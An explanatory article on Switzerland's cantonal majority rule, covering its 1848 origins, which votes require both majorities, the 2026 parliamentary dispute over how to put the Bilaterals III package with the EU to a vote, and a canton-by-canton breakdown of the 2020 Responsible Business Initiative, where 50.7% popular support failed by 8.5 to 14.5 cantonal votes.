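# The Swiss cantonal majority rule, the votes in which cantons overruled the people, and what such a rule would mean for humans among digital majorities

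## What the cantonal majority is and why Switzerland adopted it

On 29 November 2020, 50.7% of those who voted in Switzerland said yes to a constitutional amendment on the liability of Swiss companies for harm they do abroad. The amendment failed, because 14.5 of the 23 cantonal votes went against it.

Any change to the Swiss constitution needs two majorities on the same day, together called the double majority. The popular majority (in German *Volksmehr*) is more than half of the valid votes cast in the whole country. The cantonal majority (*Ständemehr*, from *Stand*, an old word for a canton) is more than half of the 23 cantonal votes, and the voters of each canton decide how it votes. Each voter fills in one ballot, which officials count towards both the national total and the canton's total. An overruled majority occurs when most voters nationwide say yes but the measure fails for lack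 of a cantonal majority. This happened ten times between 1866 and 2020.

### Cantons and half-cantons

The cantons are the member states of the Swiss federation. Each has its own constitution, parliament, government, courts and taxes. Under Article 3 of the Federal Constitution, as translated in the Swiss Parliament's *Manual* (2024), they are sovereign except where the constitution limits them, and they exercise all rights that it has not given to the Confederation, the federal state. A person is a Swiss citizen by being a citizen of a commune and of its canton.

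The cantons differ enormously in size. Schuler (2021), in the Lucerne newspaper *Willisauer Bote*, put the canton of Zurich at over 950,000 voters, Lucerne at about 280,000 and Uri at just under 27,000. Each has one cantonal vote.

Switzerland has 26 cantons but only 23 cantonal votes. Twenty cantons have a full vote each, and six, usually called half-cantons, have half a vote each: Obwalden, Nidwalden, Basel-Stadt, Basel-Landschaft, Appenzell Ausserrhoden and Appenzell Innerrhoden. These six are the halves of three old cantons that divided. Unterwalden had consisted of two separate valley communities since the Middle Ages. Appenzell split in 1597 into a Protestant and a Catholic part, and Basel split in 1833, after the countryside had taken up arms against the city over representation. The two halves of each canton governed themselves but continued to share its single vote in the Diet, the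 assembly of cantonal envoys that handled common Swiss business before 1848. The founders of the federal state kept this division of votes.

A half vote does not indicate a small population. Basel-Landschaft, which has a half vote, has several times as many inhabitants as Uri, which has a full one. A half-canton has the same control over its laws, taxes and schools as any other canton. The Swiss also do not halve the vote of every canton that divides. When Jura broke away from Bern, the new canton received a full vote and Bern kept its own. The Parlamentsdienste's *Übersichtstabelle* (2025), a table of constitutional revisions compiled by parliament's staff, lists the national vote on Jura on 24 September 1978 and its entry on 1 January 1979. That entry raised the number of cantonal votes from 22 to 23, where it remains.

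### Initiatives and referendums

Swiss voters decide national questions in several kinds of vote, and only some of these involve the cantons.

A mandatory referendum is a vote that the constitution requires even if no one requests it. It applies to every constitutional amendment that parliament passes and to a few other matters, including certain treaties. Under Article 140, these "must be put to the vote of the People and the Cantons".

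A popular initiative is an amendment that citizens propose by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Parliament can recommend that voters reject it and can also offer a counter-proposal, but it cannot keep a valid initiative off the ballot. Most initiatives are submitted as finished drafts, and these need the double majority.

An optional referendum concerns an ordinary law or a treaty that parliament has already approved. If 50,000 voters or eight cantons demand it within 100 days, the law or treaty goes to a vote. The popular majority alone decides the outcome, even when cantons demanded the vote.

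Switzerland has no popular initiative for ordinary federal laws. Citizens who want a new national rule have to write it into the constitution, which is why the constitution now contains articles on second homes and on covering one's face in public. The cantonal majority requirement therefore applies to citizens' proposals on subjects such as business regulation and health policy, as well as to changes in the basic structure of the state.

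Votes on constitutional amendments are common. Figures in the Services du Parlement's fact sheet *Fiche d'information Droit constitutionnel* (2025) add up to 68 proposed amendments that parliament dealt with in its three terms between 2011 and 2023 and that then went to a vote. Eighteen passed, including seven of the 55 that were popular initiatives. Of the 50 that failed, only two had won a popular majority. The cantonal majority therefore seldom decides a vote, but campaigners for any amendment have to take it into account from the start.

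### From a league of states to a federal state

The double majority is a compromise between centralised government and cantonal autonomy, and the Swiss had lived under both before 1848. In 1798 France invaded, proclaimed a Helvetic Republic and imposed a centralised constitution on the French model. Andreas Kley, in Diggelmann, Hertig Randall and Schindler's *Verfassungsrecht der Schweiz* (2020), a handbook of Swiss constitutional law, judges that this republic was not viable, even though it had supporters in the country. Napoleon replaced it in 1803 with the Act of Mediation, which gave most powers back to the cantons but kept Switzerland a French protectorate. Under the Act, the Diet decided by majority instead of unanimously, and the most populous cantons had two votes each, a crude weighting by population.

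After Napoleon's fall the cantons concluded a new Federal Treaty, dated 7 August 1815. It created a league of 22 states with equal votes in the Diet. Kley doubts that even this treaty was unanimous, since it took troops to make Nidwalden join. The treaty also had no amendment clause, and that gap became the central constitutional dispute of the next three decades. Liberals, who came to power in many cantons after 1830, wanted a national state with a common market and a stronger army. Conservatives answered that a treaty between sovereign states binds each state until that state agrees to change it. An attempt to revise the treaty failed in 1833.

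In 1845 seven Catholic cantons (Lucerne, Uri, Schwyz, Unterwalden, Zug, Fribourg and Valais), most of them rural and mountainous, formed a defensive alliance that their opponents named the *Sonderbund*, or separate league. The liberal majority in the Diet ordered it to dissolve in July 1847 and sent an army against it in November. The seven cantons lost the war, which lasted less than four weeks and killed about a hundred people.

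The winners now had a free hand, and the Diet debated a draft constitution from 15 May to 27 June 1848. The *Constitution fédérale de la Confédération suisse*, dated 12 September 1848, moved war and peace, customs, the post and the coinage from the cantons to the federal state. It also banned the Jesuits, whose presence in Lucerne had helped to bring on the conflict. But it did not restore the centralised republic of 1798. The cantons kept every power not handed over and got a chamber of parliament in which all full cantons had equal seats, and no later amendment could take effect without a majority of the cantons.

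That last concession gave the losers less than a veto. The seven cantons of the Sonderbund, counting both halves of Unterwalden, held 7 of the 22 cantonal votes. They needed 11 to stop an amendment, since a tie is not a majority, so they had to find another four votes among the cantons that had just defeated them. They could no longer claim, as they had under the old treaty, that no canton could be bound to a new order against its will. The liberals gave something up as well. A nationwide majority of citizens had a constitutional role of its own for the first time, but it could amend the constitution only if citizens in most of the cantons agreed.

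The double majority rule did not apply to the vote on the constitution that introduced it, because it was not yet in force. Under the transitional provisions, each canton decided by its own procedure, and the Diet then ruled on whether the constitution had been accepted. The usual national figure of 72.8% in favour is rough, because Fribourg's parliament decided without a popular vote and Lucerne counted abstainers as supporters. The cantons accepted the constitution by 15.5 to 6.5. Valais rejected it by 4,171 votes to 2,751, and Uri, Schwyz, Zug, Ticino, both halves of Unterwalden and Appenzell Innerrhoden also rejected it, but it took effect in these cantons too.

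### The amendment clause in three constitutions

Under Article 114, the last article of the 1848 constitution, a revised constitution took effect once a majority of the Swiss citizens voting and a majority of the cantons had accepted it. (Only men could vote at the federal level until 1971.) The cantons had no say in whether to begin a revision. Under Article 113, the people alone voted on that question if 50,000 citizens asked for a revision, or if one chamber of parliament wanted it and the other did not. If they voted yes, both chambers faced new elections.

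Article 6 of the same document required each canton to have a constitution that its people had accepted and could revise whenever an absolute majority of citizens demanded it. The framers insisted on plain majority rule inside a canton and required a cantonal majority as well only where the people of many cantons decided together, so they did not regard majorities as dangerous in general.

Article 114 did not say how to establish what a canton had decided, and it did not mention half-cantons. Later versions of the clause covered both. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss national votes, reproduces the text put to the vote in 1891. There the clause is Article 123 of the constitution of 1874 and has two further sentences. Under the first, a half-canton counts as half a vote. Under the second, the result of the popular vote in each canton counts as the vote of that canton, which rules out any separate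 decision by a cantonal government or parliament.

The constitution of 1874 itself had to win a double majority. A more centralist draft had failed on both counts in 1872, by 260,859 votes to 255,609 and by 13 cantons to 9. Two years later, a revised version passed by 340,199 votes to 198,013 and by 13.5 cantons to 8.5. It introduced the optional referendum, which at that time took 30,000 signatures or eight cantons to call and only a popular majority to decide.

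The rule's reach widened most in 1891, although the principle of two majorities stayed the same. Until then, citizens could demand only a total revision of the constitution. From 1891, 50,000 citizens could propose a single amendment, which needed majorities of both the people and the cantons, like any other amendment. The rule, which had protected the cantons from the federal authorities since 1848, now also protected them from proposals by groups of citizens. In 1977 the Swiss raised the number of signatures required to 100,000 for an initiative and 50,000 for an optional referendum, which are roughly the terms that apply today.

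Swiss voters approved the current constitution on 18 April 1999, with 59.2% in favour and 13 cantonal votes to 10. Under Article 142, a proposal put to the people and the cantons needs "a majority of those who vote and a majority of the Cantons". The popular result in a canton "determines the vote of the Canton", and the article names the six cantons that have half a vote each. Article 195 repeats the old closing clause, under which a revised constitution comes into force when it is "approved by the People and the Cantons". Apart from the details of counting, these provisions are essentially those of 1848.

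### Why it is not the same as the Council of States

The cantons also have their own chamber of parliament, the Council of States, which is easily confused with the cantonal majority because both give the cantons the same relative weights. Twenty cantons elect two members each and the six half-cantons elect one each, for a total of 46 seats, twice the number of cantonal votes. The other chamber, the National Council, has 200 seats, which the cantons receive in proportion to population. A federal law needs the consent of both chambers.

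However, representatives vote in the Council of States, while the voters themselves decide the cantonal majority. Envoys to the old Diet carried instructions from their cantons. Article 79 of the 1848 constitution ended that, and members of both chambers have had a free mandate ever since, which means they vote without instructions. The two members for Bern can vote against each other, and both can vote against what most people in Bern want. Under the cantonal majority, a canton's vote always follows the majority of the ballots cast there.

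The Council of States and the cantonal majority also apply at different stages. An amendment drafted in parliament needs the approval of the Council of States and then a cantonal majority, so the cantons' representatives can stop it first and their voters afterwards. The Council of States can advise against a popular initiative but cannot keep a valid one from going to a vote, so the cantonal majority is the cantons' only veto. The Council of States can block any ordinary law, but if a law passes and opponents call an optional referendum, no cantonal majority is required.

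## Deciding which questions need both majorities

The legal form of a measure, not its importance, determines whether it needs a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. In 1994 the law that made health insurance compulsory for everyone in Switzerland needed only a majority of the voters, and it passed with 51.8%. In 2021 a ban on covering one's face in public needed both majorities because its supporters had proposed it as a constitutional amendment.

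### The written list

Article 140 of the Swiss Confederation's constitution lists the measures that need both majorities, and Article 141 lists those open to an optional referendum.

| Measure | When it goes to a vote | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment by parliament | always | people and cantons |
| Popular initiative with a finished text | always, unless its authors withdraw it | people and cantons |
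| Joining a collective security organisation or a supranational community | always | people and cantons |
| Urgent law without a constitutional basis, in force for more than a year | always, within a year of its passage | people and cantons |
| Urgent law with a constitutional basis, in force for more than a year | on demand | people |
| Ordinary federal law | on demand | people |
| Treaty that Switzerland cannot terminate, that takes it into an international organisation, or that contains important legal rules | on demand | people |
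| Any other treaty | normally never | no vote |

Constitutional amendments are the easiest to recognise of the questions that need both majorities, and parliament cannot exempt one as minor. No cantonal majority is needed to begin a total revision, or to make parliament draft an amendment that citizens have requested in general terms and parliament has refused. In both cases the finished text needs both majorities.

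The clause on joining international bodies dates from 1977. It covers collective security organisations, such as the United Nations, whose members undertake to act together against an aggressor. In 1986 three quarters of the voters and every canton refused to join the UN. On 3 March 2002, 54.6% of voters said yes and the cantons agreed by 12 to 11, so one more canton's no would have kept Switzerland out. The 2002 proposal also needed both majorities because it was a popular initiative. The clause also covers supranational communities. Swiss lawyers generally use this term for bodies whose own institutions can decide by majority, across a fairly wide field, and bind people in the member states directly. The standard example is the European Union. Joining it would clearly need both majorities, but the clause does not settle whether they are also needed for a treaty that ties Switzerland closely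 to the EU without making it a member.

Urgent laws are on the list because parliament once abused them. Parliament can bring a law into force at once, before opponents have had time to gather signatures, and in the 1930s it did so often, partly to keep measures away from the voters. Citizens responded with an initiative that passed in 1949 with 50.7% of the vote. Since then, an urgent law that goes beyond the powers the constitution gives the Confederation lapses after a year unless the people and the cantons approve it, because while in force it does what would otherwise require a constitutional amendment. On 4 June 1972 the people and the cantons approved two such laws, one to cool the construction market and one to protect the franc. An urgent law with a constitutional basis, like the Covid-19 Act of 2020, goes to a vote only if someone calls a referendum, and then needs only a popular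 majority.

Voters had no right to decide on treaties until 1921, when the Swiss introduced an optional referendum for some of them. They have widened it twice, most recently in 2003. According to the federal government, that change followed a proposal by a committee of the Council of States to include treaties that contain important legal rules or require new federal laws. These include most important agreements. Voters approved the first large set of agreements with the EU in an optional referendum in 2000, with 67.2% in favour, and the Schengen and Dublin agreements on borders and asylum in another in 2005, with 54.6%.

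### The category outside the list

Three times in the twentieth century, parliament put a treaty to both the people and the cantons although the written list did not clearly require it.

The 1920 treaty was the Covenant of the League of Nations. The constitution did not then provide for referendums on treaties, but parliament judged that membership would affect Swiss neutrality too deeply for it to decide alone. On 16 May, 56.3% of voters said yes, and the cantons agreed by 11.5 to 10.5. If one half-canton had switched from yes to no, the cantons would have tied at 11 to 11, and the double-majority requirement that parliament had chosen to impose would have kept Switzerland out.

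In 1972 parliament did the same with a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU. Because Switzerland could terminate that agreement, the rules of the time did not require a vote. It was approved by 72.5% of voters and every canton. The third treaty would have taken Switzerland into the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to countries outside the EU. On 6 December 1992, 50.3% of voters and 16 of the 23 cantonal votes rejected it. Fewer than 24,000 votes separated the two sides, but the treaty would have failed under either procedure.

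Lawyers call this kind of vote a mandatory referendum *sui generis* ("of its own kind"). In a report on a bill to write the category into the constitution, the Swiss federal government described it as widely accepted unwritten constitutional law that covers treaties of a constitutional character. The government based the idea on what it called parallelism, meaning that if a rule would need a constitutional amendment at home, a treaty containing the same rule should face the same vote. Otherwise a government could use a treaty to adopt, with only a popular majority, a rule that would also need a majority of the cantons if proposed as a domestic amendment.

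The bill began as a motion by Andrea Caroni, a member of the Council of States. The National Council accepted the motion without discussion in 2015, and the Council of States accepted it by 36 votes to 9 in 2016. Année Politique Suisse records that a small minority warned the idea would cause a great deal of conflict. The warning proved right after the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, presented the bill in 2020. The government argued that the new clause would only write down existing practice, but the National Council refused to take the bill up, and parliament dropped it in 2021.

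Both sides can cite that failure. If the category was already law, it still applies, and parliament merely declined to write it down. But in declining to add constitutional treaties to the list, parliament may equally have meant the list to be complete. The precedents do not settle the matter either, because two of the three are older than the 1977 list and no treaty has gone through the procedure since the current constitution took effect in 2000.

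### The dispute over Bilaterals III

Switzerland has been debating this question since 2025 because of a package of agreements with the EU known as Bilaterals III. Swiss relations with the EU rest on separate treaties, most of them negotiated after the 1992 no vote. The EU has long wanted common rules for updating these treaties and settling disputes about them, and Switzerland broke off talks on an earlier framework agreement in 2021. The Federal Council sent the new package to parliament on 13 March 2026. The foreign ministry's summary, *Dispatch on the Switzerland-EU Package (Bilaterals III)* (EDA, 2026), gives the package's aim as securing the bilateral approach for the future.

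The argument about majorities concerns the larger part of the package, which updates existing agreements on matters such as transport, technical barriers to trade and the free movement of persons. In these fields, Switzerland would generally adopt new EU law as the EU passes it. Each new rule would still go through the usual Swiss procedure, so parliament or the voters could refuse it. The EU could then take compensatory measures, within limits that an arbitration tribunal can review.

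The Federal Council wants an optional referendum, and the wording of the constitution supports this. Switzerland would not join the EU or any other supranational community, and it would keep the right to refuse each new rule. The package contains important legal rules, but the 2003 amendment assigned treaties with such rules to the optional referendum. Earlier packages with the EU were also subject to the optional referendum.

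Those who want a double majority make two separate legal arguments. The first relies on the unwritten category. The National Council's political institutions committee called a vote of the people and the cantons "justified by its importance and constitutional nature", according to Swissinfo's *Committee calls for double-majority approval of Swiss–EU accords*. The second comes from the Swiss People's Party (SVP), the country's largest party and the package's main opponent. In its response to the government's consultation, the SVP (2025) argues that the package changes the substance of at least two articles of the constitution, Article 96 on competition and Article 121a on immigration, without changing their wording. Critics writing for Europa-Magazin add that the right to refuse new EU law will mean little in practice. They accept that adoption is not formally automatic but expect Switzerland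 to agree in nearly every case, since a country does not sign a treaty in order to break it regularly.

The weakness of this argument is that nobody has fixed how important a treaty has to be to need both majorities. The free trade agreement of 1972 needed a majority of the cantons and the Schengen agreement of 2005 did not, but it is hard to name a legal test that would require the cantons' approval for the first and not the second.

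The other argument relies on the constitution's text. Article 121a, added in 2014 through a popular initiative that won 50.3% of the vote, requires Switzerland to manage immigration by itself, with annual limits, and forbids new treaties that conflict with the article. The package would give more EU citizens a route to permanent residence. If such changes extend free movement, parliament may have to amend the constitution before it can approve the package, and no one disputes that an amendment needs a double majority.

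The disagreement here is about whether the conflict exists. Parliament carried out the 2014 initiative without setting limits on immigration from the EU, and in 2020, 61.7% of voters rejected another initiative that would have ended free movement. Both events make it harder to argue that Article 121a rules out the current free movement arrangement, but they don't settle whether the article rules out an extension.

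### What parliament has decided so far

The Council of States' political institutions committee took up the argument from Article 121a in May 2026. It proposed linking the EU treaty package to a constitutional amendment to end months of dispute over the type of referendum, blue News reported. In June the full chamber voted 24 to 20 to postpone the question and send it back to the committee, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate postpones decision on EU treaty package vote*.

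On 30 June the committee adopted a draft by 7 votes to 6. La Télé's *Accords Suisse-UE* (2026) describes it as a transitional provision that would allow the package to be approved despite the constitution's immigration rules. The committee kept the unwritten category in reserve in case the chamber rejected this plan.

The Federal Council came out against the draft on 12 August. According to La Télé's *Accords UE* (2026), it argued that the package already complies with the constitution, so no amendment is necessary; that the procedure would be unprecedented and would depart from the one the constitution lays down for treaties; and that it could become a model for future treaties. The last objection has force whatever one thinks of this package. Nothing limits what parliament can propose as an amendment, so a majority that wanted to expose another treaty to the cantons' veto could attach an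 amendment to it, even if the treaty did not conflict with the constitution.

On 30 September the Council of States voted for a double majority by 23 to 17, with 3 abstentions, as *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden* (2026) reports. It chose to pursue both routes at once, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s upper house puts its stamp on the EU deal* (2026). One is a clause in the decree that approves the treaties. Such decrees end with a line naming the referendum that applies, and the Council changed this line to require majorities of both the people and the cantons. The other is the separate constitutional amendment. The clause rests on the unwritten category and the amendment on Article 140's express wording, so a member who doubts one of them can still support the other.

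Not all the members who wanted a double majority were trying to sink the package, since the same chamber approved most of it. But they knew the requirement would make it harder to pass. An optional referendum would require just over 50% of the vote, while a study for the business federation Economiesuisse put the share needed under a double majority at nearly 60% (Rafi, *Une étude fait trembler les partisans des Bilatérales III*, 2026). Before the vote, Martin Gollmer had accused the chamber's committees of undermining the treaties, in Journal21's *Ständeräte untergraben das Paket Schweiz-EU* (2026).

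The National Council's committees then split. On 16 November the political institutions committee weighed four variants and voted 14 to 11 for a mandatory referendum. Two days later the foreign-affairs committee, which leads on the package, voted 15 to 10 for an optional one. It considered this the most appropriate type under the constitution, as Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026) reports, and rejected the constitutional amendment by 16 to 8 with one abstention. A minority wanted the unwritten category, arguing that the agreements would seriously harm Switzerland's internal structure, according to La Télé's *Accords avec l'UE* (2026).

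The full National Council began its debate in the winter session, which runs from 30 November to 18 December. On 7 December, after about six hours, it voted 120 to 70, with 5 abstentions, to go through the central decree in detail, Südostschweiz reported. The SVP spoke of a "treaty of submission". According to La Télé's *Le Conseil national entre en matière sur les Bilatérales III avec l’UE* (2026), the party objects to what it regards as the automatic adoption of EU law and to the provisions on free movement. It also tried and failed to send the package back to the Federal Council. The chamber had not yet decided on the type of referendum.

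If the National Council chooses the optional referendum, the two chambers will disagree, and the decree will pass back and forth between them. If they still disagree after three rounds each, a conciliation conference of members from both chambers proposes a compromise. If either chamber rejects the compromise, the decree fails. The dispute over the majorities could therefore stop the treaties before any citizen has voted on them. The constitutional amendment is a separate bill, which the National Council can defeat by rejecting it twice.

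### The Compass Initiative

Some opponents of the package want to settle the question in the constitution. The founders of the investment firm Partners Group, among them Alfred Gantner, launched the Compass Initiative in 2024, and supporters submitted the signatures in 2025. It would extend the mandatory referendum to treaties under which Switzerland adopts important legal rules from elsewhere, which would include Bilaterals III.

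The initiative also has a transitional clause for treaties that parliament approves before the vote on the initiative. If the initiative passes, the EU package could go to the people and the cantons even after passing an optional referendum. But the initiative is an amendment, so it also needs a double majority. In 2012, a similar initiative for mandatory votes on treaties in important fields lost in every canton and won only a quarter of the vote.

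Its test would be clearer than asking whether a treaty is important, but someone would still have to decide which legal rules are important and when a treaty provides for taking them over. Under the present system, parliament would again make that decision.

### The power to classify

The Federal Council proposes how to put a treaty to the vote, but parliament makes the final decision, according to an EDA fact sheet on the package. The Federal Supreme Court must apply federal laws even when they conflict with the constitution, and in general nobody can challenge parliament's decisions there. The cantons therefore have no legal remedy if parliament wrongly treats a measure as one that needs only a majority of the people.

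The cantons have some protection inside parliament, because any decision on the type of referendum needs the agreement of the Council of States. In the dispute over Bilaterals III, that chamber has pressed for the cantons' veto, while the Federal Council and the leading committee of the National Council have opposed it. The arrangement is still odd. A simple majority in each chamber can decide whether a measure will face a much higher hurdle later, and politicians making that decision can already estimate which hurdle the measure would clear.

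The same power exists in domestic policy, where parliament can often choose between an amendment and a statute. If the constitution already gives the Confederation authority over a subject, a statute is enough, and it needs no cantonal majority. Parliament regularly responds to a popular initiative by passing a law that meets part of the demand, known as an indirect counter-proposal, and the initiative's sponsors may then withdraw their amendment. Campaigners who wanted four weeks of paternity leave in the constitution withdrew their initiative in favour of a law granting two weeks, which 60.3% of voters approved in 2020. Campaigners for a climate article withdrew theirs in favour of a law that commits Switzerland to net-zero emissions by 2050, which 59.1% of voters approved in 2023.

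A statute gives less lasting protection than an article of the constitution, because parliament can change it later without the cantons' approval. Only people with a majority in parliament can choose a statute. Other citizens can propose only constitutional amendments, so they face the cantons' veto on subjects where the government and its allies can avoid it.

Legislators sometimes disagree about whether the constitution lets them make a change by statute or requires an amendment. When parliament opened marriage to same-sex couples, some members of the Council of States argued that the right to marry in Article 14 meant marriage between a man and a woman, so the change required an amendment. The chamber narrowly rejected that view in December 2020, and parliament passed a statute. Opponents called an optional referendum. In September 2021, 64.1% of voters approved the reform, including a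 majority in every canton, so it would have passed as an amendment too.

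## Counting the two majorities: the 2020 responsible-business vote

Once a measure needs both majorities, the count is simple arithmetic:

1. Set aside the blank and invalid ballots and add up the yes and no votes from the whole country. If more than half are yes, the measure has a popular majority.
2. Compare the yes and no votes within each canton. The side with more votes there wins the canton.
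3. Give that side one cantonal vote for a full canton and half a vote for a half-canton.
4. Add up the cantonal votes. If more than 11.5 of the 23 are for the measure, it has a cantonal majority.
5. The measure passes only if it has both majorities.

Turnout matters only in the first step, so a canton where two thirds of the electorate votes has no more weight in step 4 than one where two fifths votes.

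### Why a tie fails

Article 142 of the Swiss constitution requires a majority of the 23 cantonal votes. Half is 11.5, and votes are counted in halves, so an amendment needs at least 12 to pass and fails if 11.5 are against it. Nobody has a casting vote, and a large popular majority does not break a tie, so an even split leaves the constitution unchanged. In 1975, when there were 22 cantonal votes, an amendment on economic policy won a popular majority but failed at 11 to 11.

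Because each half-canton has half a vote, the 23 cantonal votes can tie, but only if an odd number of half-cantons vote yes. Article 142 has no rule for a tie inside a canton. Such a canton should count as a no, because the measure has not won a majority there, but anyone copying the rule would do well to state this explicitly.

### What the initiative would have done

The cantons most recently overruled a popular majority on 29 November 2020, in the vote on the Responsible Business Initiative. The initiative would have required companies based in Switzerland to respect internationally recognised human rights and environmental standards abroad. They would also have had to check whether their own operations and their subsidiaries met these standards, act on any violations and report on what they had done.

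The main dispute was about liability. Under the initiative, people harmed abroad by a company under a Swiss firm's control could have sued the Swiss firm in a Swiss court. According to *Swiss votations on November 29, 2020*, a legal commentary, the text covered control in fact as well as in law, and a firm could escape liability by proving that it had met its duty of care. One of the campaign's examples was dust from a cement plant in Nigeria owned by the Swiss group LafargeHolcim. A neighbour made ill by the dust could have sued the group in Switzerland.

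More than 60 non-governmental organisations launched the initiative in 2015 and submitted it in October 2016 with about 120,000 signatures. The Federal Council agreed with the aim but opposed the initiative and wanted no counter-proposal. Parliament worked on one anyway. *Konzernverantwortung* (Strasser 2022) recounts that the National Council backed a law for companies with more than 500 employees and a turnover above 80 million francs, and that the campaigners said they would withdraw the initiative if it passed. The Council of States preferred a version with reporting duties but no liability for parent companies. Its version prevailed in the conciliation conference, and the campaigners, who called it toothless, kept their initiative on the ballot. The Council of States, which gives small cantons more weight than the National Council does, thus helped to defeat a compromise before the cantonal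 vote defeated the initiative itself.

### The campaign

The SVP, the liberal FDP and the Christian Democratic CVP, the three large parties of the right and centre, opposed the initiative. All the other parties supported it, as did the trade unions, the environmental organisations, the churches and several cantonal branches of the CVP. The main business associations fought it, although a committee of entrepreneurs campaigned for it.

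Strasser describes the campaign as one of the longest and most intense in recent Swiss history. Supporters hung orange flags from balconies across the country, and some churches put banners on their towers. Supporters pointed to child labour and pollution and argued that respect for human rights should go without saying. According to The Local's *World's strictest corporate responsibility plan fails in Swiss vote* (2020), they accepted that most companies already behaved well but thought voluntary measures would not make the rest do the same.

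Opponents warned that the liability rule would put Swiss companies at a disadvantage, including small ones that did nothing wrong. Supporters replied that the rule was meant for large groups, and the proposed article did require parliament to take account of small and medium-sized companies. Opponents also said that judging business in other countries by Swiss law was a kind of neocolonialism.

The supporters had spent years building a national movement, while the opponents ran a short campaign concentrated on the smaller cantons, where they could hope to win the cantonal majority even if they lost the national vote.

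### The result

The official figures are in Bundesrat (2021), the Federal Council's decree on the result. The Council issued it only in April 2021, after the Federal Supreme Court had dealt with seven complaints. Of 5,495,345 people entitled to vote, 47.04% returned a ballot. After officials set aside 16,187 blank and 7,844 invalid ballots, 2,560,809 valid votes remained, of which 1,299,129 were yes and 1,261,680 were no. The initiative therefore won a popular majority of 50.7%, with a lead of 37,449 votes.

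The table shows the rest of the count, with the cantons in order of their share of yes votes.

| Canton | Yes | No | Yes share | Cantonal votes for | Cantonal votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jura | 14,823 | 6,757 | 68.7% | 1 | |
| Neuchâtel | 29,809 | 16,334 | 64.6% | 1 | |
| Geneva | 78,349 | 43,768 | 64.2% | 1 | |
| Basel-Stadt | 38,573 | 23,710 | 61.9% | 0.5 | |
| Vaud | 127,545 | 85,585 | 59.8% | 1 | |
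| Fribourg | 52,614 | 40,404 | 56.6% | 1 | |
| Bern | 194,750 | 161,904 | 54.6% | 1 | |
| Ticino | 51,750 | 43,794 | 54.2% | 1 | |
| Zurich | 250,337 | 223,523 | 52.8% | 1 | |
| Basel-Landschaft | 40,349 | 44,529 | 47.5% | | 0.5 |
| Schaffhausen | 15,689 | 17,520 | 47.2% | | 1 |
| Glarus | 5,003 | 5,611 | 47.1% | | 1 |
| Graubünden | 27,734 | 32,887 | 45.7% | | 1 |
| Valais | 45,635 | 56,429 | 44.7% | | 1 |
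| Lucerne | 58,599 | 74,310 | 44.1% | | 1 |
| Solothurn | 36,174 | 46,366 | 43.8% | | 1 |
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden | 8,519 | 11,074 | 43.5% | | 0.5 |
| Aargau | 80,361 | 106,212 | 43.1% | | 1 |
| Thurgau | 32,347 | 44,025 | 42.4% | | 1 |
| St Gallen | 62,491 | 85,169 | 42.3% | | 1 |
| Uri | 4,934 | 6,963 | 41.5% | | 1 |
| Obwalden | 4,760 | 8,390 | 36.2% | | 0.5 |
| Zug | 15,365 | 28,234 | 35.2% | | 1 |
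| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 1,729 | 3,214 | 35.0% | | 0.5 |
| Nidwalden | 5,095 | 10,726 | 32.2% | | 0.5 |
| Schwyz | 15,795 | 34,242 | 31.6% | | 1 |
| Switzerland | 1,299,129 | 1,261,680 | 50.7% | 8.5 | 14.5 |

The decree gives the cantonal result as "8 1/2" to "12 5/2", where "12 5/2" means twelve full cantons and five half-cantons, or 14.5 votes. Reports of Swiss votes sometimes count cantons instead of cantonal votes. SwissCommunity, a publication for Swiss citizens abroad, correctly reported that nine of the 26 cantons voted yes, but one of them, Basel-Stadt, has only half a vote.

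### How 50.7% became 8.5 to 14.5

The no side's majorities were, on the whole, slightly larger than the yes side's. In the nine cantons that accepted the initiative, taken together, 56.5% of voters said yes, while in the 17 that rejected it, 57.2% said no. So the yes side did not win a few cantons by needlessly large margins while the no side won many narrowly.

The popular and cantonal majorities differed because the cantons that voted yes tended to be larger. They cast about 175,000 valid votes per cantonal vote, compared with about 74,000 in the cantons that voted no. Together the yes cantons had 58% of the valid votes but 37% of the cantonal votes. Yes led by 41,960 votes in Vaud, more than its national lead, while no led by 2,029 in Uri. Each canton had one cantonal vote, so the two results cancelled out in the cantonal count.

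Cantonal borders had a small effect on the count too. Basel-Stadt voted yes and Basel-Landschaft no, so their half votes also cancelled out. If the two had still been one canton, it would have accepted the initiative by 78,922 votes to 68,239, and the cantonal result would have been 9 to 14.

The initiative fell 3.5 cantonal votes short of the 12 it needed. If 2,236 no voters had voted yes instead (305 in Glarus, 916 in Schaffhausen and 1,015 in Uri), the cantons would have tied at 11.5 and the initiative would still have failed. Another 743 in Appenzell Innerrhoden would have brought it to 12 and changed the constitution. To remove the popular majority, 18,725 yes voters would have had to switch.

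But those 2,979 voters would have had to live in exactly the right places, and two of the four cantons were not close in percentage terms. It is more realistic to measure the shortfall by assuming that support rose by the same amount everywhere. The initiative would then have needed about 4.3 more percentage points, or about 55% of the national vote, to win Graubünden and with it the twelfth cantonal vote.

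### Who voted yes

*VOX-Analyse November 2020* (Golder, Mousson and colleagues, 2021) describes the two sides using a survey of 3,054 eligible voters conducted after the vote. The Federal Chancellery paid for the study.

Party mattered most to how people voted. The initiative won over 96% of Green sympathisers, 89% of Social Democrats and 63% of Green Liberals, but only 28% of CVP, 19% of FDP and 15% of SVP sympathisers. People who placed themselves in the political centre split evenly, an unusually good result for a proposal from the left.

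Support also differed by sex, with 57% of women and 43% of men in favour. It fell with age, from 64% among voters under 30 to 39% among those aged 70 or over. It rose with education and tended to fall with income. The churches' campaign seems to have had limited reach, since 45% of members of religious communities voted yes, against 62% of non-members. The exception was Protestants who went to church at least once a month, 68% of whom voted yes, compared with 40% of Catholics who went as often.

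Turnout probably helped the yes side. Among people under 40, 56% of women voted but only 32% of men, a very unusual gap. The yes side led nationally by only 1.5 percentage points, so this gap may have been enough to produce the popular majority.

Yes voters mostly cited human rights and companies' global responsibility. No voters worried about bureaucracy, practical difficulties and harm to the economy, and some doubted that Switzerland could achieve much alone. Most No voters nevertheless agreed that no company should gain an advantage at the expense of human rights or the environment, so the two sides disagreed more about the means than the aim.

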